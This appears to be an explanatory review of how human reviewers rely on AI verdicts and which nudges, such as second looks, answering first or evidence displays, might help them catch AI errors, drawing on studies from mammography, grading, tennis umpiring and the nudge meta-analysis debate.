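# Nudges for human reviewers in AI-assisted review: second looks, evidence requests, escalation and pauses

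## How people review cases with AI, and how their errors are measured

In AI-assisted review, an AI supplies a verdict, a piece of evidence, a warning flag or a draft, and a person, called the reviewer, decides the case. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram on which software has marked a suspicious patch, a teacher confirms or changes a mark proposed by a grading program, or a caseworker checks a benefit payment that a model has flagged. Organisations use human reviewers partly because a person can be held legally responsible for a decision and software cannot, and partly because they expect the reviewer to catch the software's mistakes.

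That expectation often fails. Reviewers accept wrong verdicts that they would have rejected on their own, and they also reject correct ones. Researchers have looked for inexpensive interventions that improve the reviewer's judgment without taking the decision away. Many are nudges, which change how or when a case appears but leave every option open and carry no penalty. For example, an interface can ask for the reviewer's own answer before showing the AI's, prompt a second look at a doubtful case, or display the relevant evidence. Other interventions change who reviews what, for example by sending only the hard cases to a person, handing a case to a colleague who has never seen it, or having a tired reviewer stop for a while. Tests of these interventions need to count the two kinds of error separately, because an intervention can make people more accurate overall but worse at catching the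 AI's mistakes.

### Three arrangements

In some workplaces and experiments, the reviewer sees the AI's verdict before forming a judgment. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave Greek teachers a pupil's exercise that already carried a mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. They told some of the teachers that an AI had set the original mark.

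The AI's verdict can also arrive after the reviewer has looked at the case. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared the two orders. Participants who searched a display before seeing the computer's cues missed fewer targets than those who had the cues from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. Laboratory studies usually have participants answer before seeing the advice, because a first answer lets the experimenter measure what the advice changed. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used a step-by-step protocol and 20 used novices. Much of what researchers know about reliance therefore comes from novices answering in stages, rather than from professionals who see the verdict as soon as they open a file.

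In a third arrangement, the AI filters cases and the reviewer sees only those it passes on. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. One version sends people only the payments that the AI flags, and another adds ordinary review of unflagged cases. When the AI flags 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target under AI-only review and 25 under the combined version. If it flags all of those errors, the counts rise to 21 and 27. The combined version still does better because the AI can't detect some types of error, and reviewers can't catch errors in payments they don't see. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the clinical evidence, describes a worse example. An outside check of a sepsis alert installed in hundreds of US hospitals found that it missed two-thirds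 of sepsis episodes across 38,455 hospital stays, and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance means either following the AI when it is wrong, or doing worse on those cases than one would have done unaided. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right. A reviewer can meet the first definition of over-reliance without meeting the second, because someone who accepts a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone, in which case the AI did no harm. Only a comparison with unaided work on the same cases can show whether the AI made the reviewer do worse, and many experiments lack that comparison.

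Automation bias can lead people to over-rely on automated output, accepting it in place of their own search for information. Eye-tracking gives nearly direct evidence of this. In a study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also made fewer fixations and had shorter gazes on the cases that the AI had wrongly passed. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found that physicians kept to an AI's wrong classifications even when they had evidence available that contradicted them.

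Two numbers capture most of this. One is the reviewer's accuracy on cases the AI gets right, $a_R$. The other is the reviewer's accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong, $a_W$. If the AI is right on a share $p$ of cases, the reviewer's overall accuracy is

$$A = p\,a_R + (1-p)\,a_W.$$

A low $a_R$ suggests under-reliance and a low $a_W$ suggests over-reliance, but each should be compared with the same person's unaided score on the same cases. For yes-or-no decisions, $a_W$ is the share of AI errors that the reviewer catches. With more than two options, it can be lower than that share, because a reviewer can reject a wrong verdict and choose another wrong one.

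In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, an AI gets 900 right. A reviewer working alone gets 80% of those 900 right and 60% of the other 100 (cases that software gets wrong are often hard for people too). When the reviewer can see the AI's verdict, their accuracy rises to 95% on the 900 and drops to 30% on the 100.

| | Correct where the AI is right (900) | Correct where the AI is wrong (100) | Correct overall (1,000) |
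|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer unaided | 720 | 60 | 780 |
| Reviewer with AI | 855 | 30 | 885 |
| AI alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |

Overall accuracy rises from 78% to 88.5%, but the reviewer catches half as many AI errors. If the reviewer's purpose was to catch those errors, the arrangement has made the reviewer half as useful, and the overall accuracy figure doesn't show this.

These numbers are invented, but real data show a milder form of the same imbalance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence items, 76 of which the model had answered wrongly. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model got right and by 5.3 points on the items it got wrong. The smaller gain was not statistically significant.

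The table also shows why improving matters is hard. The aided reviewer beats the AI alone only if the AI errors caught outnumber the correct verdicts spoiled, that is, if

$$(1-p)\,a_W > p\,(1-a_R).$$

In this example, the reviewer corrects 30 of the AI's 100 errors and overturns 45 of its 900 correct verdicts, which leaves 885 cases decided correctly. Suppose a nudge makes the reviewer more suspicious and raises the number of corrected errors from 30 to 50. If the reviewer still overturns only 45 correct verdicts, the total rises to 905, which is better than the AI's 900 alone. But a more suspicious reviewer also tends to doubt correct verdicts. If the reviewer's accuracy on the 900 falls from 95% to 92%, the reviewer overturns 72 of them and the total drops to 878, lower than before the nudge. When the AI is right nine times in ten, losing one percentage point of accuracy on its correct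 cases cancels a gain of nine points on its errors. At 99% accuracy, the ratio is 99 to 1. A useful nudge therefore has to help the reviewer distinguish the AI's errors from its correct verdicts, because general wariness of the AI will usually lower overall accuracy.

### Two standards of success

A reviewer working with AI can be judged by whether the two together do better than the AI alone, or by whether they do at least as well as the unaided person. The aided reviewer in the table beats the unaided person by 105 cases but falls 15 cases short of the AI alone.

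This split result is to be expected whenever the AI is more accurate than the person. Their separate scores are then far apart, and a reviewer who defers to the AI some of the time scores somewhere between them. When the person is more accurate, the failure reverses. For example, a reviewer who scores 81% alone and 77% with the help of an AI that scores 73% does better than the AI but worse than they did alone.

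In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) describe an experiment in which the benefit of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. Several tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, a large improvement but still below the AI alone. When classifying photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know when to trust themselves over the AI, which is a reasonable guess about the mechanism.

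Their meta-analysis pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The unit is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was stronger (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options as most reviewers do, the combination also did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.27). The experiments varied enormously, so none of these averages predicts how a particular design will perform. The overall pattern held when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used a pipeline of AI agents to repeat the analysis for generative AI. Drawing on 420 papers, almost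 all different from those in the first analysis, they found effects of 0.53 relative to people alone and −0.35 relative to the better of the two. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes could be used for the second figure, because most experimenters never test the AI on its own.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap in a randomised trial of 50 physicians, who worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference well within chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Stronger models have since made the first standard harder to meet.

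The right standard depends on what the alternative to the reviewer is. If an organisation could lawfully let the AI decide, a reviewer who makes decisions less accurate than the AI's own is hard to defend on accuracy alone. If the law or professional ethics requires a person, the reviewer should be compared with an unaided person. Anyone who employs the reviewer as a safeguard should make this second comparison separately for the cases the AI gets wrong. The reviewer in the table fails it, scoring 30 against the unaided person's 60.

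### How large the problem is

The best-known demonstration comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. The experimenters deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

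| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Weighted by the fake AI's 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions, the inexperienced readers' overall accuracy was about 62%, compared with 70% for the AI. These readers rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*.

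Some of the inexperienced readers' 60-point drop in the table could reflect harder images rather than bad advice, because the two columns cover different mammograms and the radiologists never read the 12 misleading cases without a suggestion. Experiments with an unaided comparison suggest that bad advice does cause a large part of such drops, at least for beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. McKnight's Senior Living reports a study in which clinicians diagnosed correctly 73.0% of the time unaided. Their accuracy rose 2.9 points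 with a standard AI model and fell 11.3 points with a systematically biased one.

Experience seems to help, though in Dratsch's trial even the very experienced got most of the misleading cases wrong. It is less clear that teaching people about AI protects them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the experimenters had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points. It named the right diagnosis first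 in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages cover all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three without errors, the loss on the other three was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so the erroneous advice lowered the group's scores even though many participants never looked at it.

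Qazi's trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. No group worked without AI, so the 14 points measure how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice. The trial does not show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-written messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they missed omissions about as often as incorrect statements.

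The experiment by Goulas and colleagues bears on whether people defer to an AI more than to a colleague or are quicker to correct its mistakes. It varied only whether a mark was labelled as an AI's or a colleague's. All 1,339 teachers saw a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The right mark was 8 for some pupils and 2 for others, and teachers could easily work it out from a list showing which of the exercise's five answers were correct. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI had set it ended up further from the right mark than those who thought a colleague had. The average distance was about 1.6 points with the AI label and 1.4 with the colleague label, and after statistical adjustment it was 22% larger with the AI label. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

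These results give little support to the idea that experts over-correct when they believe they are checking an AI. When the mark was too generous, teachers thought less of the AI than of the human marker, and the statistical analysis links that lower opinion to stronger corrections, but the net effect was indistinguishable from zero. More strikingly, much of the error remained whether the mark was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Teachers given a mark that was three points too harsh had the answer key, yet their final marks were still, on average, about half that distance from the fair mark.

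Since no teacher saw a correct mark, the experiment could not have detected the usual kind of under-reliance. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, did find it in an online fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The same reviewer can therefore make less effort when the AI is confident and still discount its prediction when the two disagree. Discounting may partly explain why the physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues gained so little from a model that far outscored them, but nobody measured the cause.

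### Why planted errors may mislead

In Dratsch's test set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, compared with 50% in the misled half of Qazi's trial and 100% for Goulas's teachers. Experimenters plant errors at these rates because $a_W$ is an average over AI errors, and a good AI makes few. At an error rate of 1%, a trial of 1,000 cases yields ten AI errors, and if a nudge raised the number caught from three to six, the difference could easily be due to chance. But reviewers behave differently when errors are rare, so a catch rate measured at a 30% error rate may not hold at 1%.

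The clearest evidence comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 images in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be chance. The pattern fits a shift in threshold, in which people who seldom see a target become less ready to report one and quicker to stop looking. *The message matters* cites many laboratory studies with the same result.

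There are two reasons for caution in applying this result to AI. First, the radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, so the sessions differed in more than how rare cancer was. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Second, the study tested rare cancers, which are a close analogy to rare AI errors but not the same thing.

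Reviewers also have an economic reason to check less when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) considers a reviewer who can verify each of nine lines in a draft at three minutes a line, where a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking every line takes 27 minutes, which is 4.5% of ten hours, so it saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. In the paper's experiment, which included no people, an AI reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep human supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets more accurate.

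This suggests that trials with many planted errors overstate the reviewer's catch rate, because a participant who notices several blunders in an hour has more reason to stay alert than a clerk who has seen 300 sound verdicts in a row. Such trials also overstate the total damage. If 30% of verdicts are wrong and reviewers follow 80% of those, 240 errors get through in every 1,000 cases. If only 1% are wrong, fewer than ten get through, even when reviewers follow 95% of them. A higher volume of cases can offset some of the benefit of a low error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the case of an agency whose applications triple because applicants use AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half.

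Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones a real system makes, and a wrong answer in an experiment hurts nobody. Evans and colleagues avoided some of these problems by gradually adding cases with known answers to the ordinary queue, and no radiologist reported recognising one. They proposed the method as a routine check on performance, but it collects data slowly. With 100 cases spread over nine months and 14 radiologists, each radiologist saw about eight.

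## What makes an intervention a nudge, and how helping differs from policing

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in their 2008 book of that name. They used it for a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. People must also be able to avoid a nudge with little effort or expense. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* likewise excludes constraints, mandates, and direct penalties or rewards. An organisation that wants its reviewers to catch more of the AI's errors could nudge them by adding a line of text to their screens. Docking their pay for each miss would not be a nudge, because it penalises them financially.

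Many well-known nudges favour an option that the designer has picked in advance, such as joining a pension plan. In AI-assisted review nobody knows the right verdict beforehand, so a nudge usually has to favour a way of working, such as looking again. Adapted to that setting, the definition gives four tests:

- **Every option stays open.** After the prompt, the reviewer can still accept, reject or amend the AI's verdict.
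- **Refusing costs little.** The reviewer can dismiss the prompt in a second or two, and keeping a verdict takes no more work than changing it.
- **No penalty follows.** Ignoring the prompt does not affect the reviewer's pay, rating or standing.
- **The reason is visible.** The reviewer can see why the prompt appeared, for example because the AI's confidence was low or because the system picks one case in fifty at random.

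The last test goes beyond Thaler and Sunstein's definition. Review work needs it because a reviewer who doesn't know why a prompt appeared may take it as a hint that the verdict is wrong, and change the verdict. Openness seems to do little to weaken a nudge. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review of research on self-regulation, telling people about a nudge does not change how susceptible they are to it, but whether they already wanted the option it favours does.

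A nudge can pass all four tests and still do harm. If a screen opens with the AI's verdict already selected, the reviewer can change it with one click and nobody will object, but the design makes it easier to rely too much on the AI.

### Nudges and their neighbours

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudges with boosts, which build a person's competence instead of changing their surroundings. One way to tell them apart is to see what lasts after the intervention ends. A reviewer who has learned to recognise a model's typical errors keeps the skill after training, whereas a reminder works mainly while it is on the screen. *Emotion Beyond Bias* predicts that nudges suit choices people make once, and that boosts suit behaviour they must produce anew each time. Checking an AI's verdicts is the second kind of task. The prediction is untested, but if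 it is right, a review nudge has to keep appearing, which risks alert fatigue, the decline in attention to prompts as they become frequent.

Cognitive forcing adds a required step, such as waiting or giving an initial answer, that makes the reviewer think before accepting the AI's output. A post signed Jessica on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog suggests using a bare interruption as a baseline for cleverer designs. If a detailed explanation improves decisions no more than a plain "stop and think", the interruption probably caused the improvement. A trial of an elaborate prompt therefore needs a comparison group that gets only a pause.

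Performance monitoring records what reviewers do so that someone can judge them, and mandatory sign-off stops a decision from taking effect until another person approves it. Both change the consequences of a decision as well as its presentation. Real designs often mix these elements, and the tests help sort them.

| Intervention | Every option open | Refusing costs little | No penalty | Reason visible |
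|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory 30-second wait | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if explained |
| Supervisor's approval needed only to override the AI | In name | No | Depends on the supervisor | Yes |
| Seeded case whose result affects pay | Yes | Nothing to refuse | No | No |
| Re-review in the VERDICT study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A compulsory 30-second wait, which the computer scientist Zana Buçinca and colleagues have tested, is cognitive forcing. The reviewer can still choose any verdict but can't decline the wait. It would be a nudge if it had a skip button. The wait adds 20 minutes a day for someone with 40 cases, and three hours and 20 minutes for someone with 400.

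Requiring a supervisor's approval only for overrides makes disagreeing with the AI harder than agreeing with it, and the resulting harm may not show up in overall accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the aided reviewer overturned 75 of the AI's verdicts, 30 of them wrong and 45 correct. Suppose the approval rule leads that reviewer to give up a third of each kind of override. The reviewer now catches 20 errors and overturns 30 correct verdicts, so the number of correct decisions rises from 885 to 890. A manager who tracked only overall accuracy would call the rule a success, even though the reviewer catches a third fewer errors.

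A seeded case has a known answer, like the old mammograms that Evans and colleagues added to a hospital's workload. Once its result affects reviewers' pay, it becomes monitoring with a financial incentive. This might well make reviewers more careful, since any case could be a seeded one. But the mix of seeded cases then matters a great deal, because if most of them are AI errors, reviewers can protect their pay by rejecting more of the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong.

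### A second look that allowed for disagreement

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) introduces VERDICT, an AI system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. The researchers scored it against labels set by a majority vote of five AI judges. To check those labels, a clinician judged 32 patient-trial pairs without seeing how they had been labeled, and disagreed with the label on 15. The researchers then asked for a second look at those 15.

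This time the clinician saw the label, the reasoning of all five judges, and one to three explanations from trial-matching systems. The clinician could revise the verdict, keep it, or mark the pair as ambiguous, and had to give a one-line reason for any choice. The instructions said the aim was to separate wrong labels from legitimate disagreement. They also said that keeping the first verdict was acceptable and that nobody should treat it as an error to correct. The design passes all four tests, since keeping a verdict took as much writing as changing it.

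The clinician marked ten pairs as ambiguous, revised four towards the label and kept one unchanged. If each ambiguous pair counts as half an agreement, agreement between the clinician and the labels rose from 17 of the 32 pairs to 26. These figures provide little evidence about the wording itself, because nobody tried a different version and the clinician was a co-author who knew the aims of the research.

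The materials were also one-sided, because every matching-system explanation shown supported the label. Only disagreements got a second look, so the exercise could raise agreement but not lower it. A prompt can therefore leave reviewers entirely free to disagree and still steer them through the evidence it puts beside the question. The exercise would have been more balanced if it had included some pairs on which the clinician had agreed with the label, and some explanations that contradicted the label.

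The "ambiguous" option was useful because it revealed that much of the disagreement was about which rule to apply. A form that offered only "right" and "wrong" would have hidden this. The original instructions had told the clinician to treat anything missing from a patient's chart as not established, while the AI judges were willing to leave such gaps to be resolved at the screening visit.

### The argument for helping over policing

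Policing means checking reviewers' decisions and penalising their mistakes. One argument against it is that surveillance changes which mistakes people try to avoid. For example, reviewers who get into trouble for overturning correct verdicts can protect themselves by accepting more verdicts, right or wrong, which raises their accuracy where the AI is right ($a_R$) and lowers it where the AI is wrong ($a_W$). Another argument is that penalties discourage people from admitting mistakes, and organisations rely partly on those admissions to learn how their reviewers and software fail.

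The effect of threatening reviewers with a penalty depends on why they err. If they could do better by trying harder, the threat might raise both $a_R$ and $a_W$. If they are already trying and the errors are hard to see, the threat can only raise one by lowering the other.

Professional tennis offers unusually good data on this trade-off. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied umpires before and after tournaments let players challenge calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. This reverses the roles in AI-assisted review, because the umpire calls first, without seeing the system's output, and a successful challenge overturns the call in front of the crowd. Hawk-Eye was already recording landing spots at some tournaments before challenges began, so the researchers could mark calls as right or wrong in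 both periods. The data covered 109 matches without challenges and 589 with them.

Under Hawk-Eye review, umpires became more likely to call close balls in. Wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from a base of about 25%, among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. Wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it. This may be because the rules make wrong "in" calls easier to correct. Overturning an "in" call usually settles who won the point, but a wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players can dispute that decision too. Within matches, umpires' close calls also shifted away from whichever mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and shifted further when that mistake was a wrong "out".

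Overall accuracy did not suffer. Within 100 mm of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, a difference that could be chance. Having a machine to catch their mistakes evidently did not make umpires careless, which is a common worry about such systems, but there is no firm evidence that it made them more accurate either.

Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and nearly all the matches without challenges came before those with them. Almog and colleagues measured the shift as the change in errors just outside the line minus the change just inside it. This difference was 14.5 points in the full data but 10.2 points among tournaments observed in both periods, where it was not statistically significant. Umpires may also have learned from the replays that they had been too quick to call close balls out. Among balls within 20 mm of the line, the share they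 called in rose from 42.8% to 49.0%.

If the umpires' shift was a response to being corrected, it happened without any formal penalty, since the bodies that grade umpires did not use Hawk-Eye data in the first couple of years. Public embarrassment and an awkward ruling may have been enough, so the "no penalty" test should cover those as well. A dashboard that shows the whole team who overrode the AI most often could fail that test. Recommendations alone can have a similar effect. Albright, cited by Almog and colleagues, found that lenient bail recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the underlying risk information stayed the same. One explanation is that following a recommendation protects a judge from blame if things go wrong.

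Shifting errors from one kind to the other is not always bad, however. In Almog and colleagues' calculations, when the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful and correcting them costs nothing, the umpires' response justifies spending about 32% more on review than if their calls had stayed the same. It justifies spending less once a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call. An organisation that especially wants to avoid missing AI errors could deliberately make those misses the more embarrassing mistake, but if its AI is right nine times in ten, reviewers would wrongly overturn many correct verdicts.

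### Evidence from monitoring and from radiology

Studies of ordinary workplaces measure errors less precisely but cover more kinds of job. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found no performance gain from monitoring that lacked an explicit purpose. Workers had more positive attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. The team published the meta-analysis in *Personnel Psychology* as *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023).

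Other results suggest that monitoring can improve people's work. Carroll (2006) pooled earlier studies and found that more electronic monitoring went with better performance. In *The Invisible Eye?*, a field study of employees whose employer scored their calls, shorter gaps between assessments went with higher call quality. These are correlations, and frequent assessment may help because it gives people feedback, which is closer to helping than to policing. In an experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer automation errors. The monitoring studies mostly don't show whether better average performance hides a shift from one kind of error to another.

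Radiology has tried both helping and policing in reviewing its own doctors. The definitive check on a report would be to compare it with what eventually happened to the patient, but that is slow and expensive. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* explains that agreement between radiologists became the accepted substitute. The American College of Radiology based its scoring programme, RADPEER, on such agreement. When radiologists compare a new scan with an earlier one, they also score their agreement with the earlier report from 1 to 4. *Quality care and safety know no borders* describes RADPEER's purpose as documenting radiologists' performance for the public, insurers and government, as well as finding areas to improve. The programme was never only policing, because the scores also let radiologists compare themselves with their peers in confidence. Still, a bad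 score goes on a colleague's record, which gives the radiologist scoring the report a reason to be lenient.

Peer learning drops the emphasis on scores. *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* describes its use in one abdominal imaging department. Radiologists submit some cases because they must and others by choice, and a committee meets monthly to discuss those that hold a lesson. The department describes the process as educational and non-punitive, and it still satisfies the accrediting bodies that require peer review. Testing whether candour also leads to fewer missed findings would require comparing miss rates under peer learning and score-based review.

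Helping also has a limit, because a prompt that is easy to dismiss does nothing about a reviewer who dismisses every prompt and approves cases without reading them. An organisation needs some monitoring to detect this, but it can limit the harm to reviewers' candour by keeping the monitoring separate from the records of second looks and admitted mistakes.

### The dispute over whether nudges work

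Even if helping is better in principle, nudges may be too weak to matter. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found a small to medium average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. They also reported moderate publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They averaged over several statistical models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better.

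| Type of nudge | Average before correction | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Information, such as making facts visible | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The title of the reanalysis is easy to misread, because for nudges as a whole the corrected data fit "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally well. The evidence against an average effect was strong only for information nudges and moderate for assistance nudges. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied between studies, so some nudges may work even if the average one does not. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They named defaults as one of the few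 exceptions to their pessimism.

Some critics reject averaging the effects at all. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn looked up the studies with the most extreme effects in the data. The largest effect on food choice, 3.08 standard deviations, came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and people ate more. The study's author told them that it involved no nudging.

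*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) objects that the near-zero averages depend on assuming that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Because 91% of the published effects are positive, that assumption implies that many harmful nudges went unpublished. The data would look much the same if most nudges did a little good and a few did a lot. This criticism of the correction is fair, but the article's alternative estimate of 0.26 is less persuasive. It is the average of only the positive half of the curve from Maier's model. The positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average, and someone choosing a nudge doesn't know in advance which half it will fall in.

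Trials by government "nudge units" avoid much of this problem because researchers obtained the complete record, including the failures. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* summarises DellaVigna and Linos's comparison of these trials with studies in academic journals. Across 126 nudge-unit trials with 23 million people, nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in the journals. Data Colada, a blog by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, found that removing one paper about bananas cuts the journal figure to 6.4. This suggests that typical nudges have small, real effects and that small published studies exaggerate them. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result for incentives, nudges and boosts combined. The average effect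 fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, and a lot of variation remained unexplained.

These studies mostly test ways to get people to do something, such as eat differently or save energy. A review nudge also needs to improve verdicts, and it can make reviewers look twice without doing so. The general evidence therefore gives no direct estimate of how well review nudges work, but it does suggest which kinds are more likely to help. A standing notice that the AI can make mistakes is an information nudge, the type with the weakest record. Defaults have the best record, but a default verdict favours one answer, so it is safer to use defaults to set the order of steps, for example by opening the evidence before the verdict.

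It also suggests how large a trial has to be. If reviewers catch 30% of an AI's errors, a trial needs about 460 AI errors in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an 8.7-point improvement. Detecting a 1.4-point improvement with the same probability takes about 17,000 errors per group, or 1.7 million cases per group if the AI errs in 1% of them. If review nudges are as weak as those in the government trials, most laboratory studies with a few dozen reviewers will miss the effect, and those that do find a significant gain will overstate it.

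## Asking for a judgment before showing the AI's answer

An interface can hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own judgment. The reviewer then sees the AI's answer and can keep or change their judgment. This is one form of cognitive forcing, and others make the reviewer wait or answer a question about the AI's reasoning.

Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers should give their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. The case for it seems strong, because a reviewer who has already reached a conclusion can weigh it against a wrong verdict from the AI. Requiring reviewers to answer first sometimes reduces over-reliance, but the original experiment showed no gain in overall accuracy. In a recent trial, physicians who answered first still gave up correct answers when the AI began to fail.

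### From emergency medicine to software

The idea comes from emergency medicine, where doctors make many quick decisions by recognising patterns. In 2003 the emergency physician Pat Croskerry published a paper on "cognitive forcing strategies" for clinical decisions. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes such a strategy as deliberately choosing analytic reasoning when intuition may lead to error. For example, a doctor might make it a rule to look for a second fracture after finding one on an X-ray.

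Teaching doctors to do this has had mixed results. The review cites a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals made fewer mistakes on written cases after learning about cognitive errors and how to counter them. It also cites a study by Sherbino in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors on computer-based cases.

Training works only if the doctor remembers to use it. A checklist or a compulsory "diagnostic time-out" makes the step part of the decision, and software can enforce it every time. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought this approach to AI interfaces. Buçinca and colleagues argued that explanations had failed to reduce over-reliance because people rarely study them, and that designers needed to make people think about each case.

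### What the argument requires

The argument for forcing makes three claims:

1. Reviewers accept AI output by habit. They form a general opinion of how good the AI is and follow it accordingly, without assessing each verdict.
2. A required first step makes them reason about the case.
3. Having reached a sound conclusion, they hold on to it when the AI gives a wrong one.

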